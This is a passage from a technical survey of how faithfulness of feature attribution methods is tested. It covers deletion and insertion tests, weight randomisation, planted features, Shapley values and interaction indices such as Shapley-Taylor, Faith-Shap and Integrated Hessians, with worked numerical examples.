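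In one example, a model gives a film review a score of 0.78 for being positive. The score is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, and 0.50 with no text. Retention is the ratio of the two gains over the no-text score, 0.22/0.28, or 79%. The tester repeats the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. If the chosen words have higher retention than 46 of those sets, their win rate is 92%, compared with about 50% for random words.

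The tester can delete the remaining tokens or replace them with text from other examples. The choice mattered most for Llama 3.2 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Scores based on the model's attention weights had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. The win rate for gradient scores stayed at about 83% either way, so the choice determined which of the two methods looked better.

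That gap is an outlier. On the three tasks with short texts, the median difference between deletion and replacement was 1.7 points. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate. Across all four English tasks, switching between deletion and replacement moved attention's win rate across 50% in only 3 of 28 combinations of model and task, once by less than a point. But these figures leave out a third option, replacing words with an "unknown word" marker. On short reviews, this gave attention a win rate of 12.9% on GPT-2, compared with 59.8% for deletion. *ICE* excludes this option from its main results because it makes models like GPT-2 produce degenerate output.

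*ICE* calls an attribution "anti-faithful" if its win rate is below 50%, as it was for 18 of the 56 English results with deletion. But 16 of those 18 had win rates above 40%. The published 95% confidence intervals extend about 2 to 6 points on each side, so several of these attributions may be no worse than random.

A random control also doesn't solve the problem of interactions. Suppose the tester keeps only one feature in the three-feature example. Features x1 and x2 have the highest Shapley values, but keeping x1 alone gives an output of 0, while keeping x3 alone gives 1. The top feature therefore has a 0% win rate against a random one, even though x1 contributes more than x3 to the full output.

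### A case study with breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. They ran the deletion test with four ways of removing image patches. One of these, attention masking, stops the transformer from reading a patch at all. Of the attribution methods, Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with attention weights from across the layers, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. Lower deletion scores are better.

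| Order of removal | Black patches | Darkest value in the scan | White patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of attribution methods depends strongly on how the tester removes patches. That seems overstated for the best methods. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places every time, with overlapping confidence intervals. Which of the two came first also depended on whether the test used insertion or only the first 30% of deletion, but the margins were again small.

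How well the test separates a good explanation from a random one changes much more. With black patches, it barely separates them. "Black" means ten standard deviations below the average, darker than anything in the test scans. A model that gave the same three probabilities for every altered scan would average 0.333 on this measure. The random order scored 0.355, so the black patches probably removed most of the model's response regardless of where they were placed.

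Scores also depend on whether a map is made for one class. Some attention-based methods give the same map for every class. To compare them fairly with the others, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the class-specific maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. This raised Grad-CAM's deletion score with attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, so much of its advantage had come from using class-specific maps.

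They also say that patch size can affect these tests, as can the choice between tracking the model's confidence in the predicted class and in the correct class, but they didn't vary either. The choice of class could matter a great deal here, because the model classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, and the two classes differ for the rest.

### Randomising the model's weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check for which we know at least part of the correct answer in advance. The tester replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers, recomputes the attribution map for the same image and compares the two maps. If they are nearly the same, the original map can't be showing what the model learned.

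For example, changing the weights in the three-feature function to get x1·x2 + 4·x3 changes the Shapley values from 2, 2, 1 to 0.5, 0.5, 4. A method that just returned the input values would fail because it would give 1, 1, 1 both times. The edge detector with the perfect consensus score would also fail.

Testers usually compare the maps by rank correlation, and a method passes if the correlation is close to zero. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because two maps of random noise are uncorrelated too.

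Gevaert and colleagues summarise three objections to the test that randomises a model's weights. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the result may depend on the task the model was trained for. The data might matter, for instance, when Integrated Gradients uses a black baseline. It then gives every black pixel in a handwritten digit a score of zero before and after randomisation, so maps of the absolute scores can look alike whatever the weights are. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that if the tester randomises only some layers, channels with high activity still tend to contribute strongly to the output, so even a faithful map may stay partly the same. Hedström and colleagues showed in the same year that uncorrelated noise gets the best possible result, so the test may favour noisy methods such as the plain gradient.

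Gevaert and colleagues reply that none of this disputes the principle that an attribution should depend on the model's weights. They randomised the entire network, which deals with Binder's objection, and ran the check separately on eight datasets, counting a correlation above 0.2 as a failure. Guided Backpropagation, which blocks negative gradients on their way back through the network, failed on all eight, while the gradient and Integrated Gradients passed on all of them. XRAI, which scores regions instead of pixels, passed on MNIST, where its developers had tested it, but failed on other datasets. This supports Yona and Greenfeld's point that a pass on one dataset may not hold on another. The objection about noise still stands, so a pass is much weaker evidence than a failure.

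### Planting a feature

Another way to get a known answer is to plant an important feature in the data. Li and colleagues painted patches on ImageNet photographs, changed the labels of the patched images and trained models on them. They argue that no other pattern could lead to the right prediction, so they treat the patch as the correct explanation. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad matched the patch almost perfectly, with scores of 0.998 to 1.000, while a random map scored 0.078. The test clearly separates these methods from random scores, but it is so easy that it can't separate them from one another.

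A planted feature can serve as the known answer in a test only if the model uses it. Najafi and colleagues' smaller network had failed to learn its task, so an accurate explanation need not show the interaction they planted. A model can also be accurate without using the planted feature. If every patched photograph is also slightly brighter, the model may rely on brightness, and a faithful map that doesn't highlight the patch would fail the test.

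The tester can check this by removing the patch from images that have it, adding it to images that don't, and seeing whether the predictions change. Even if they do, the model may also be using other features. For example, if a patch swaps the labels "cat" and "dog", the model still has to recognise the animal, so a map that shows only the patch is incomplete.

Gevaert and colleagues use a version that needs no retraining. They add an adversarial patch, designed to change the model's prediction, and measure how well the highest-scoring pixels overlap with it. The changed prediction shows that the patch affected the model. But perhaps only a few of its pixels caused the change, and a map that correctly picked out those few would score badly. These patches also tend to have strong contrast, so a method that only finds edges could score well.

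### A reporting protocol

Gevaert and colleagues recommend choosing a control and a set of tests, discarding methods that fail the weight check, and then comparing the rest with the control and with each other. We can add the two ways of removing features from *ICE* and the damaged explanations from Barr and colleagues:

1. State which output and baseline the attribution uses, and whether readers should rely on the ranking of the scores or also on their sizes.
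2. Check the tests on this model by shuffling explanations between inputs. Discard any test whose results don't get steadily worse.
3. Randomise all the weights and recompute the attribution. Reject the method if the scores hardly change.
4. Run one test that removes the top features and one that keeps only them, each with at least two fills. If readers will rely on the sizes, also measure infidelity over random masks.
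5. Run the same tests on random scores, on equal scores and, for images, on an edge detector. Report confidence intervals for the differences.

For this model and this kind of input, the ranking is faithful if it clearly beats the random scores and the edge detector in both kinds of test and with every fill. The sizes are faithful too if they predict the masked outputs much better than equal scores do. If the verdict changes with the fill, the report should give both results and leave the question open. If the attribution does well when the tester keeps the top features but badly when the tester removes them, the cause may be redundant evidence or an interaction.

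The table applies the main checks to the Shapley values in the three-feature example.

| Check | Shapley values 2, 2, 1 | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 1.50 | 1.61, average of all six orders |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 2.17 | 1.61, average of all six orders |
| Infidelity over all eight masks (lower is better) | 2.00 | 2.17, with a score of 5/3 for every feature |
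| Scores after changing the function to x1·x2 + 4·x3 | 0.5, 0.5, 4 | 2, 2, 1 again would be a failure |

The scores pass the weight check, and no order does better than their ranking on insertion. On deletion the ranking beats the average, but it does better than only two of the six orders and worse than two others. The sizes of the scores predict the masked outputs barely better than equal scores would. Under this protocol we couldn't call the scores faithful in either sense, although they are the exact Shapley values. Better tests wouldn't change that, because no separate scores for x1 and x2 can predict the output on all eight masks.

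## Why do single-feature scores fail when features interact?

In the three-feature example, no single score for x1 can be right on every mask, because the effect of x1 depends on x2. The smallest possible error depends on the function and on which masks we count.

### AND, OR and exclusive-or

Suppose features x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, the input is (1,1), and the baseline is (0,0). AND outputs 1 only if both features are 1. OR outputs 1 if at least one is, and exclusive-or outputs 1 if exactly one is.

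| Function | Neither kept | Only x1 | Only x2 | Both | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

For AND, adding either feature alone to the baseline does nothing, yet each has a Shapley value of a half, because whichever feature is added second raises the output by 1. For OR, whichever is added first raises the output by 1, so the Shapley values are the same. A user who wants to lower the output can't tell from these scores whether to remove one feature, which is enough for AND, or both, which OR requires. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two functions, but it gives both features of OR a score of zero, as it would for a model that ignores its input.

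For exclusive-or, a feature adds 1 if it arrives first and subtracts 1 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is zero. Any other method that satisfies completeness and symmetry also gives both features a score of zero, even though the model depends on both. Completeness requires the scores to sum to zero because the output at (1,1) is the same as at the baseline, and symmetry requires them to be equal because the features have interchangeable roles. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs true-or-false functions, for any number of features from three up, in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero.

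Nonzero scores can be uninformative too. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) considers a model that multiplies independent features, each with a mean of zero. When removed features are filled in by averaging over the data, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If three features have the values 10, 0.5 and 0.2, the output is 1 and each feature scores a third.

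To measure the interaction between two features, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, use a second difference:

interaction = f(both) − f(only x1) − f(only x2) + f(neither)

The interaction between x1 and x2 is zero if adding x1 has the same effect with and without x2. It is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for exclusive-or. They give negation as an example from text. A model that rates film reviews should show an interaction between "not" and "good", and they write that the network needs fixing if it doesn't.

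### The smallest error that single scores can have

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, add up an attribution's errors over every mask:

total insertion error = Σ | f(S) − f(∅) − Σ φᵢ |

The outer sum runs over all 2ⁿ sets S of features, and the inner sum runs over the features in S. f(∅) is the output at the baseline. Unlike the insertion curve, this measure depends on the sizes of the scores and covers every mask.

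We can find the smallest possible total for the three-feature example by hand. Start with the four masks that leave out x3, and combine their errors (before taking absolute values) in the same way as the second difference:

error(both) − error(only x1) − error(only x2) + error(neither)

The scores of x1 and x2 each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so each cancels out, leaving only the interaction, which is 4. The absolute errors on these four masks must therefore add up to at least 4, whatever the scores are. The same argument works for the four masks that keep x3, because the score of x3 also cancels out. The total insertion error is therefore at least 4 + 4 = 8.

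Many sets of scores reach this minimum. The Shapley values 2, 2, 1 have a total error of 8. So do the scores 0, 0, 1, which give the interacting pair no credit, and 4, 0, 1, which give all the pair's credit to x1. Total error is therefore no reason to prefer any of the three. The leave-one-out scores 4, 4, 1 have a total error of 24.

Suppose we instead give the group {x1, x2} a score of 4 and the group {x3} a score of 1, and count a group's score only when the mask keeps all its members. The predictions are then exact on all eight masks. This explanation uses two numbers, while the single-feature explanation used three, so its better fit doesn't come from having more numbers to adjust.

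### Two overlapping products

You and colleagues study networks that compute each prediction as a sum of contributions from single features or groups, and they built one of their own, also called Sum-of-Parts, that uses groups. Their lower bound for single features concerns a function with two product terms. They split n features into three blocks of equal size, A, B and C. One term multiplies all the features in A and B, and the other multiplies all those in B and C. With six features the function is

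f = x1·x2·x3·x4 + x3·x4·x5·x6

The output is 2 when every feature is 1, and the baseline is zero.

We can find the best scores with a linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints. The absolute errors aren't linear, so we introduce a variable for each mask, require it to be at least the error and at least minus the error, and minimise the sum of these variables.

The dual of this linear program gives lower bounds on the total error. We give each mask a weight between −1 and 1 so that, for every feature, the weights of the masks that keep it sum to zero. When we add up the masks' errors multiplied by these weights, the scores cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the model's outputs. No attribution can have a total error smaller than this sum. The proof for the three-feature example used such weights, all +1 or −1.

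The theorem of You and colleagues shows that any permissible weights give a lower bound, but not how large that bound is. Setting every weight to zero, for example, is permissible and gives a bound of zero. They found the size numerically by running a solver for 2 to 20 features, then fitted an exponential curve to the results. They present exponential growth as a conjecture in their appendix but as a theorem on their DebugML project page.

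For this function, the conjecture turns out to be true, and we can find the exact minimum. With six features and all scores set to zero, the only errors are on masks with a nonzero output. Six masks have an output of 1 and the full input has an output of 2, so the total error is 8. The following weights show that no scores do better:

- +1 for those seven masks
- −7/8 for the 16 masks that keep one feature from A or C and any selection from B
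- −1/2 for the six masks that keep two features from A and C together and none from B
- 0 for all the others

Each feature in B appears in all seven masks of the first kind and in eight of the 16, so its weighted count is 7 − 8 × 7/8 = 0. Each feature in A or C appears in five, four and three masks of the respective kinds, so its weighted count is 5 − 3.5 − 1.5 = 0. The weighted sum of the outputs is 8, equal to the total for all-zero scores.

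Similar weights exist whenever n is a larger multiple of three, so the minimum is 2·2^(n/3), which doubles with every three features added. The fitted curve gives about 17 for six features, where the minimum is 8, and about 139 for 18 features, where the minimum is 128.

You et al. prove that the error can be zero when groups of features are scored. In the example, the group of A and B and the group of B and C each get a score of 1. More generally, a polynomial whose terms use m different sets of features needs at most m groups, each with a score equal to the value of its terms at the input. If a mask removes any feature in a group, that feature takes the baseline value of zero, so the group's terms become zero and its score also drops out.

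Scoring interacting features together gives a short explanation only if the polynomial has few terms. The OR of two features is x1 + x2 − x1·x2, so it needs three groups, with scores of 1, 1 and −1. An OR of 20 features needs 1,048,575 groups, because every possible product appears. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) reports a related trade-off from a user study, in which explanations that modelled interactions tended to be more accurate, but machine-learning practitioners made better use of additive ones.

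### Does exponential growth matter?

The total error is a sum over 2ⁿ masks, so it can grow while the error on a typical mask shrinks. In the two-term function, all-zero scores have an average error of 8/64, or 0.125, with six features. With 18 features, the average is about 0.0005, because a random mask almost never keeps every feature in a term. By this average, the scores become nearly perfect as features are added, although they account for none of the output of 2.

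The average error shrinks as n grows only if we allow scores that don't add up to the output. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value satisfy completeness, which requires scores to add up to it. For any mask and its opposite, which keeps exactly the features that the first one removes, complete scores predict outputs that add up to 2. The true outputs add up to only 0 or 1, except when the pair is the full input and the baseline. With six features, the total error is therefore at least 56, or 0.875 per mask, and the Shapley values reach this minimum. As n grows, the average error approaches 1, which is half of the output being explained.

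Deletion gives a similar result. The deletion error of a mask measures how far the summed scores of the removed features are from the drop from the full output. For a single product of n features, all-zero scores have a total insertion error of 1, because they are wrong only at the full input. Deletion compares every mask with the full input, so these scores are wrong on every mask that removes anything. For even n, the smallest possible total deletion error is the number of ways to choose half of the features, minus 1. With 20 features, that is 184,755, or 0.18 per mask. The curve that You and colleagues fitted to this case gives a close estimate of about 185,000.

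Someone who asks why a model gave an output usually wants to know what would happen without one or two of the features. Masks that remove so few features are close to the full input, where the error doesn't shrink. Take two features from block B, which appear in both terms. Removing either one, or both, lowers the output from 2 to 0, so their interaction when all the other features are present is 2. The errors of single-feature scores on the full input and these three masks therefore add up to at least 2, an average of at least 0.5, however many features the function has.

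Random masks would rarely test the effect of removing a single feature, since only 0.002% of masks remove exactly one when there are 20 features. The Shapley value is less affected because it is the best additive fit, subject to completeness, under a different weighting of the masks. The formula for this weighting, given in *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025), assigns about 15% of the weight to masks that remove exactly one of 20 features. For explaining a single prediction, errors near the full input seem more important than growth in the total error, which comes mostly from masks nobody will ask about.

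You and colleagues also conclude that networks built from single-feature contributions can't model even simple polynomials, but this doesn't follow from the bound. Their definition lets the coefficients depend on the whole input, so the network can use different contributions for every input. For example, Shapley values recomputed for each input always sum to the right output, even if the values for one input poorly predict the outputs for masked versions of it. The conclusion does hold for generalized additive models, in which each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's value.

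### Interaction in the model and correlation in the data

The errors that You et al. calculate come entirely from interactions in the function, because their error formula replaces removed features with zeros and never uses the data distribution. They describe the features in their functions as "highly correlated", but correlation is a property of the data and means that one feature's value helps predict another's.

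Features can interact without being correlated, as when the output is the exclusive-or of two independent fair coin flips. The two flips together determine the output, but a classifier that sees only one of them can do no better than guessing. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) uses exclusive-or to show that testing one feature at a time can miss such an interaction.

Features can be correlated without interacting. Suppose a model computes x1 + x2 and the two columns always hold the same value. At (1,1) with a baseline of zero, scores of 1 and 1 exactly predict the model's output under every mask, so the features don't need a group score even though they are perfectly correlated.

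Correlation can create an apparent interaction if we change how we fill in the removed features. Suppose both columns average zero, and we replace a removed feature with values consistent with the one that remains. If we keep only x1, which is 1, we fill in x2 as 1 too, so the output is 2. The same happens if we keep only x2. The four masked outputs are 0, 2, 2 and 2, which are twice the outputs of OR. The second difference is −2, even though the model only adds the two features.

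This way of filling in missing features can also give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Kumar and colleagues analyse the case where a dataset contains an exact copy of a feature. Suppose a model adds two independent features that each average zero across the data and equal 1 for the input being explained. Both have a Shapley value of 1. If the dataset also includes a copy of the second feature, and the model ignores that copy, the first feature still gets 1, but the second feature and its copy get ½ each. With a fixed baseline, the copy would get zero.

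A single dataset can contain both interactions and dependencies between features. In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) predict house prices from longitude, latitude and distance to the ocean. Longitude and latitude interact, because each is of limited use alone but together they give the exact location, which is very informative. Distance to the ocean is useful alone, but it depends on longitude and latitude, so those two features can replace it.

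The effects of interaction and correlation can cancel out. König and colleagues compare two cases in which each feature has a variance of 1. In the first, the target is X1 + X2 and the features are independent. In the second, the target is X1 + X2 + √6·X1·X2 and the features have a correlation of 0.5. In both cases, either feature alone explains half of the target's variance and the two together explain all of it. An analyst who knows only these three figures can't detect the interaction or the correlation in the second case.

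Enouen and Liu compared additive models with ordinary neural networks on the same data to measure how much accuracy a model loses without interactions. For hourly bicycle rentals, the additive model had a normalised squared error of 17.4%, compared with 6.6% for the network. Allowing a few features to interact reduced the additive model's error to 6.2%. The hour of the day affects rentals differently on working days, so the model needs a joint term for the hour and whether it is a working day.

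A dataset on tree cover illustrates correlation, because certain soils occur only at certain altitudes. The additive model was 72.4% accurate, the network 80.4%, and an additive model with some interactions 82.2%. Correlation alone probably doesn't explain the first model's lower accuracy, because an additive model can use both altitude and soil even when they are correlated. The improvement from adding interactions suggests that altitude, soil or other features also interact.

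The gap was much larger for photographs of 200 bird species, where the additive model identified 33.2% correctly and the full network 65.0%. Letting patches interact within blocks of 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 raised the additive model's accuracy to about 46%. They acknowledge that part of the remaining gap may come from how they built and trained the additive models, rather than from interactions between patches farther apart.

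Enouen and Liu suggest this comparison as a check on SHAP. If an additive model matches the original model's accuracy, they consider SHAP explanations generally trustworthy for that dataset. But two models can be equally accurate and compute different functions, so the original may still use interactions. They also mention training the additive model to reproduce the original's predictions. Measuring how closely it does so is a safer check.

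Other estimates of how common interactions are depend on the method used to detect them. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) found interactions in about 71% of the explanations in its benchmark. Its method also found some in models built to be additive, so the true share may be lower. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) avoided this problem by deriving the correct contributions from each model's structure. They tested popular methods, including LIME and SHAP, on thousands of synthetic tasks and several real ones. Every method eventually gave wrong scores, especially when features interacted.

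## How can the joint effect of a group of features be defined and scored?

Two features interact if their second difference is nonzero for at least one choice of the other features to keep. More generally, a group of features interacts non-additively if we can't write the function as a sum of terms that each leave out at least one member of the group. In the three-feature example, x1 and x2 interact because no such sum equals 4·x1·x2 + x3. All three features don't interact as a group, because the first term leaves out x3 and the second leaves out x1 and x2.

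### One number for every group

The Harsanyi dividend of a group is what the group adds beyond the dividends of all the smaller groups within it. It is named after the game theorist John Harsanyi, and mathematicians call it the Möbius coefficient. The dividend of the empty set is the output at the baseline. Working upwards from there gives a formula that alternately adds and subtracts outputs:

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · f(T), summing over every set T within S, including S itself

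For a pair this is the second difference at the baseline. For three features it is

f(all three) − f(each pair) + f(each single feature) − f(∅)

In the three-feature example, the pair x1 and x2 has a dividend of 4, and x3 has a dividend of 1. The triple's dividend is 5 − (4 + 1 + 1) + (0 + 0 + 1) − 0 = 0, and the remaining dividends are also zero.

The output on any mask is the sum of the dividends of every group that the mask keeps whole. This holds because each dividend is the amount that the smaller groups don't account for. Splitting each dividend equally among its group's members gives the Shapley values, so x1 gets half of 4.

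There are as many dividends as masks, so the full list only restates the model's outputs. Dividends for large groups are also unreliable if the outputs are estimates. A dividend for ten features combines 1,024 outputs, so if their errors are independent and equally large, its error is typically 32 times that of a single output. The list is a usable explanation only if nearly all the dividends are zero. Methods for long texts assume this, often using a related list called the Fourier form.

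### Three ways to shorten the list

We can instead limit the order, meaning the size of the largest group that gets a score. With 20 features and an order of 2, there are 20 scores for single features and 190 for pairs. We then have to decide what to do with the dividends of larger groups.

Three indices define and score joint effects differently. Each adapts to groups the Shapley value's axioms about unused features, interchangeable features and sums of models. When groups are scored as well as single features, these axioms no longer determine a unique set of scores, even with completeness, so each index needs another axiom.

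The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens axiomatized in 1999, also uses random orders. We treat two features as one player, switch the players on in a random order, and record the pair's second difference when its turn comes. The score is the average over all orders. An additional recursive axiom requires a pair's score to equal the first feature's Shapley value when the second is always present, minus the first feature's Shapley value when the second is always absent. In the three-feature example, this gives x1 and x2 a pair score of 4 − 0 = 4. The single features keep their Shapley values of 2, 2 and 1, so the scores add up to 9 instead of 5, and the index does not satisfy completeness.

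The Shapley-Taylor index, from Dhamdhere and colleagues, restores completeness. Groups smaller than the chosen order, which is the largest group size scored, keep their dividends. The index splits each larger group's dividend equally among its subgroups of that order. The extra axiom, interaction distribution, prevents any part of a larger interaction from going to groups below that size. At order 2, the individual features in the three-feature example score 0, 0 and 1, and the pair scores 4.

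Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from prediction instead. They use a surrogate that predicts the output on a mask by adding the scores of all the groups that the mask keeps whole, up to the chosen order. Faith-Shap is the set of scores that minimises

Σ w(S) · [ f(S) − surrogate(S) ]²

w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The surrogate must also be exact at the baseline and the full input. Tsai and colleagues prove that, among indices that are the best fit under some weighting, only this one satisfies completeness and the other shared axioms. At order 1 it is the Shapley value.

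At order 2, the scoring methods differ in how much of the dividend of a group of t features they give to each pair within it. The shares in the table follow from the published formulas.

| Index | Complete? | Extra axiom | Each pair's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | No | Recursion | 1/(t − 1) |
| Shapley-Taylor | Yes | Larger interactions go only to groups of the highest allowed size | 2/(t(t − 1)) |
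| Faith-Shap | Yes | Best weighted fit | 6/(t(t + 1)) |

When t = 2, every share is 1, so the three indices give the same pair scores if no interaction involves more than two features. With larger interactions, the Faith-Shap pair shares add up to more than the dividend, and negative single-feature scores offset the excess.

### A three-way interaction

Dhamdhere and colleagues compare their index with the Shapley interaction index on a function that has one three-way term. With a coefficient of 6 it is

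f = x1 + x2 + x3 + 6·x1·x2·x3

The output is 1 with one feature present, 2 with two and 9 with all three. The table adds Faith-Shap and compares the outputs each list predicts.

| Scores | Each feature | Each pair | Triple | Predicted output with 1, 2 and 3 features | Squared error over all masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1, 2, 9 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction, order 2 | 3 | 3 | none | 3, 9, 18 | 240 |
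| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 1 | 2 | none | 1, 4, 9 | 12 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 0 | 3 | none | 0, 3, 9 | 6 |

Faith-Shap has half the squared error of Shapley-Taylor, but it is exact on only two of the eight masks, while Shapley-Taylor is exact on five. Both have a total absolute error of 6, the lowest possible for any list that stops at pairs.

The single-feature scores also mean different things. Shapley-Taylor gives each feature a score of 1, which is what it adds on its own. Faith-Shap gives each feature zero because this makes the pair scores fit better, so the zero does not mean that the feature has no effect alone.

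Dhamdhere and colleagues raise a similar objection to the Shapley interaction index. To make the index complete, they subtract half of each pair score from the Shapley values of its two features. They say the resulting single-feature scores turn negative when the coefficient exceeds 3, but by their own formula the scores are 3 − 3 = 0 at a coefficient of 6 and turn negative only above that. Faith-Shap gives the same scores for this function, so the objection applies to both.

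The best fit also depends on how we weight the masks. If we weight all masks equally, we get an index called Faith-Banzhaf, which lowers the squared error here to 4.5. But it predicts 0.75 at the baseline and 8.25 at the full input, so it isn't complete.

### What averaging over contexts can hide

Tsai and colleagues give an example that favours their index, Faith-Shap. Eleven people are available for a task that needs at least two, so one person alone produces zero. A team of two or more produces the number of people minus 0.1 for every pair, because some pairs don't cooperate. At order 2, Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, as if people helped each other. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, which is much closer to the 1 per person and −0.1 per pair in the formula for teams of two or more.

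The sign differs because Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap weight the empty team differently. Two people added to an empty team produce 1.9 together, and either produces nothing alone, so the second difference there is 1.9. Shapley-Taylor gives this one case a weight of 2/11, while Faith-Shap gives it 1/22. However, Faith-Shap predicts that one person working alone would produce 0.95, when the true output is 0.

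Both Faith-Shap and the Shapley interaction index can give interacting features a joint score of 0. One example is a majority vote of three features, which outputs 1 if at least two are present. Each pair has a dividend of 1, and the triple has a dividend of −2. Both indices add half of the triple's dividend to each pair's own, so each pair scores 1 − 1 = 0. At order 2, Faith-Shap therefore reduces the vote to three separate contributions of 1/3, whereas Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each single feature 0.

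The zero from the Shapley interaction index is a correct average, although Dhamdhere and colleagues call it unexpected. Two votes have a second difference of +1 when the third is absent and −1 when it is present. These cancel, so the average hides the interaction, just as the Shapley value hides the effects of the features in exclusive-or.

Scores for pairs can still reveal effects that single scores don't. Tsai and colleagues explained a language model's ratings of film reviews. In a positive review containing the words "never forgot", both words had negative scores individually, but the pair scored +0.818.

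### Integrated Hessians: applying a gradient method twice

The indices above only use outputs on masks. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, instead extend Integrated Gradients to pairs. The Integrated Gradients score of x1 is itself a function of the whole input, so we can apply Integrated Gradients to that score and ask how much each feature contributed to it. For two different features i and j, this gives

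Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

In the three-feature example, the first pass gives x1 a score of 2·x1·x2, which is 2 at (1,1,1). This score is again a product of x1 and x2, so the second pass splits it equally, giving 1 to x1 and 1 to x2. The second pass splits x2's score in the same way.

| Score being explained | Part due to x1 | Part due to x2 | Part due to x3 |
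|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 (2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x3 (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Integrated Hessians gives the pair the two off-diagonal entries, a total of 2, and gives x1 and x2 1 each. The dividend gives the pair 4 and the single features 0, because neither has an effect alone. Integrated Hessians splits each product equally among its factors, then splits each factor's score the same way, so half of x1's score is assigned to x1 itself, even though the method never tests x1 alone.

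Janizek and colleagues call the diagonal entry a feature's main effect after subtracting its interactions. This is misleading for x1, whose main effect would be 1 even though changing x1 alone at the baseline doesn't change the output. The interpretation is correct for a feature that doesn't interact, such as x3.

Dividends depend only on a function's outputs on 0-or-1 masks, whereas Integrated Hessians depends on its values between the baseline and the input. The functions x1·x2 and x1²·x2 agree on every mask, so they have the same dividends, but Integrated Hessians gives the pair a total of 1/2 in the first and 4/9 in the second. Using intermediate values is helpful when they make sense, as with temperature, and less so for a word that is either present or absent.

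Integrating along the path helps when the function is flat near the input. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on exclusive-or. Its input Hessian was zero at all four inputs, but Integrated Hessians found the negative interaction at (1,1). They also applied the method to the review "this movie was not bad". In a transformer that classified the review correctly, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. In a simpler network that got it wrong, most interactions were negative, such as that between "movie" and "not".

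They also tested the method by removing interactions from simulated data and retraining. According to the text, it beat every other method on all five types of interaction. But according to the figure caption for one type, the exception was an estimate of the Shapley interaction index, which takes far more computation.

### Repeating the operation

*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) treats Integrated Gradients as an operator that turns one function into another, so we can apply it any number of times. Applying it twice gives Integrated Hessians, and applying it three times gives scores for triples of features. Adding the scores over one position gives the scores of the next lower order, just as each row in the table above adds up to an ordinary Integrated Gradients score.

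In the three-feature example, each further application brings the result closer to the dividends. The entry that belongs only to x1 is 2 after one application, 1 after two and 0.5 after three. The total for entries that involve both x1 and x2 goes from 0 to 2 to 3, and approaches 4 without reaching it. The number of entries grows by a factor of n with each application.

Butler and colleagues fitted a model to 500 noisy points from a function of eight features with two three-way products and one two-way product. The second- and third-order scores recovered the expected structure. Butler and colleagues also drew the second-order scores as a graph, with an edge between features that interact. A three-way product gives the same three edges as three two-way products of the same features, so the graph alone can't show which the model uses.

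### Integrated Directional Gradients and groups from a parse tree

In text, we may already know which groups to score. Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, take them from a parse tree, which divides a sentence into phrases and words. For each group, they measure the slope of the output in the direction that moves only the group's features, and average it along the straight line from the baseline to the input. They then take the absolute value of each average and rescale these values to add up to 1 over all the groups in the tree. Each rescaled value is the group's "dividend", and a phrase's final score is the sum of the dividends of all the groups inside it.

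These are not Harsanyi dividends. Before the absolute value and rescaling, the slope for a group works out to

(sum of the Integrated Gradients scores in the group) / (length of the group's change from the baseline)

This is 4/√2, or about 2.8, for x1 and x2 in the three-feature example. The function 2·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 gives the same number, although its features don't interact. Exclusive-or gives zero because both of its Integrated Gradients scores are zero.

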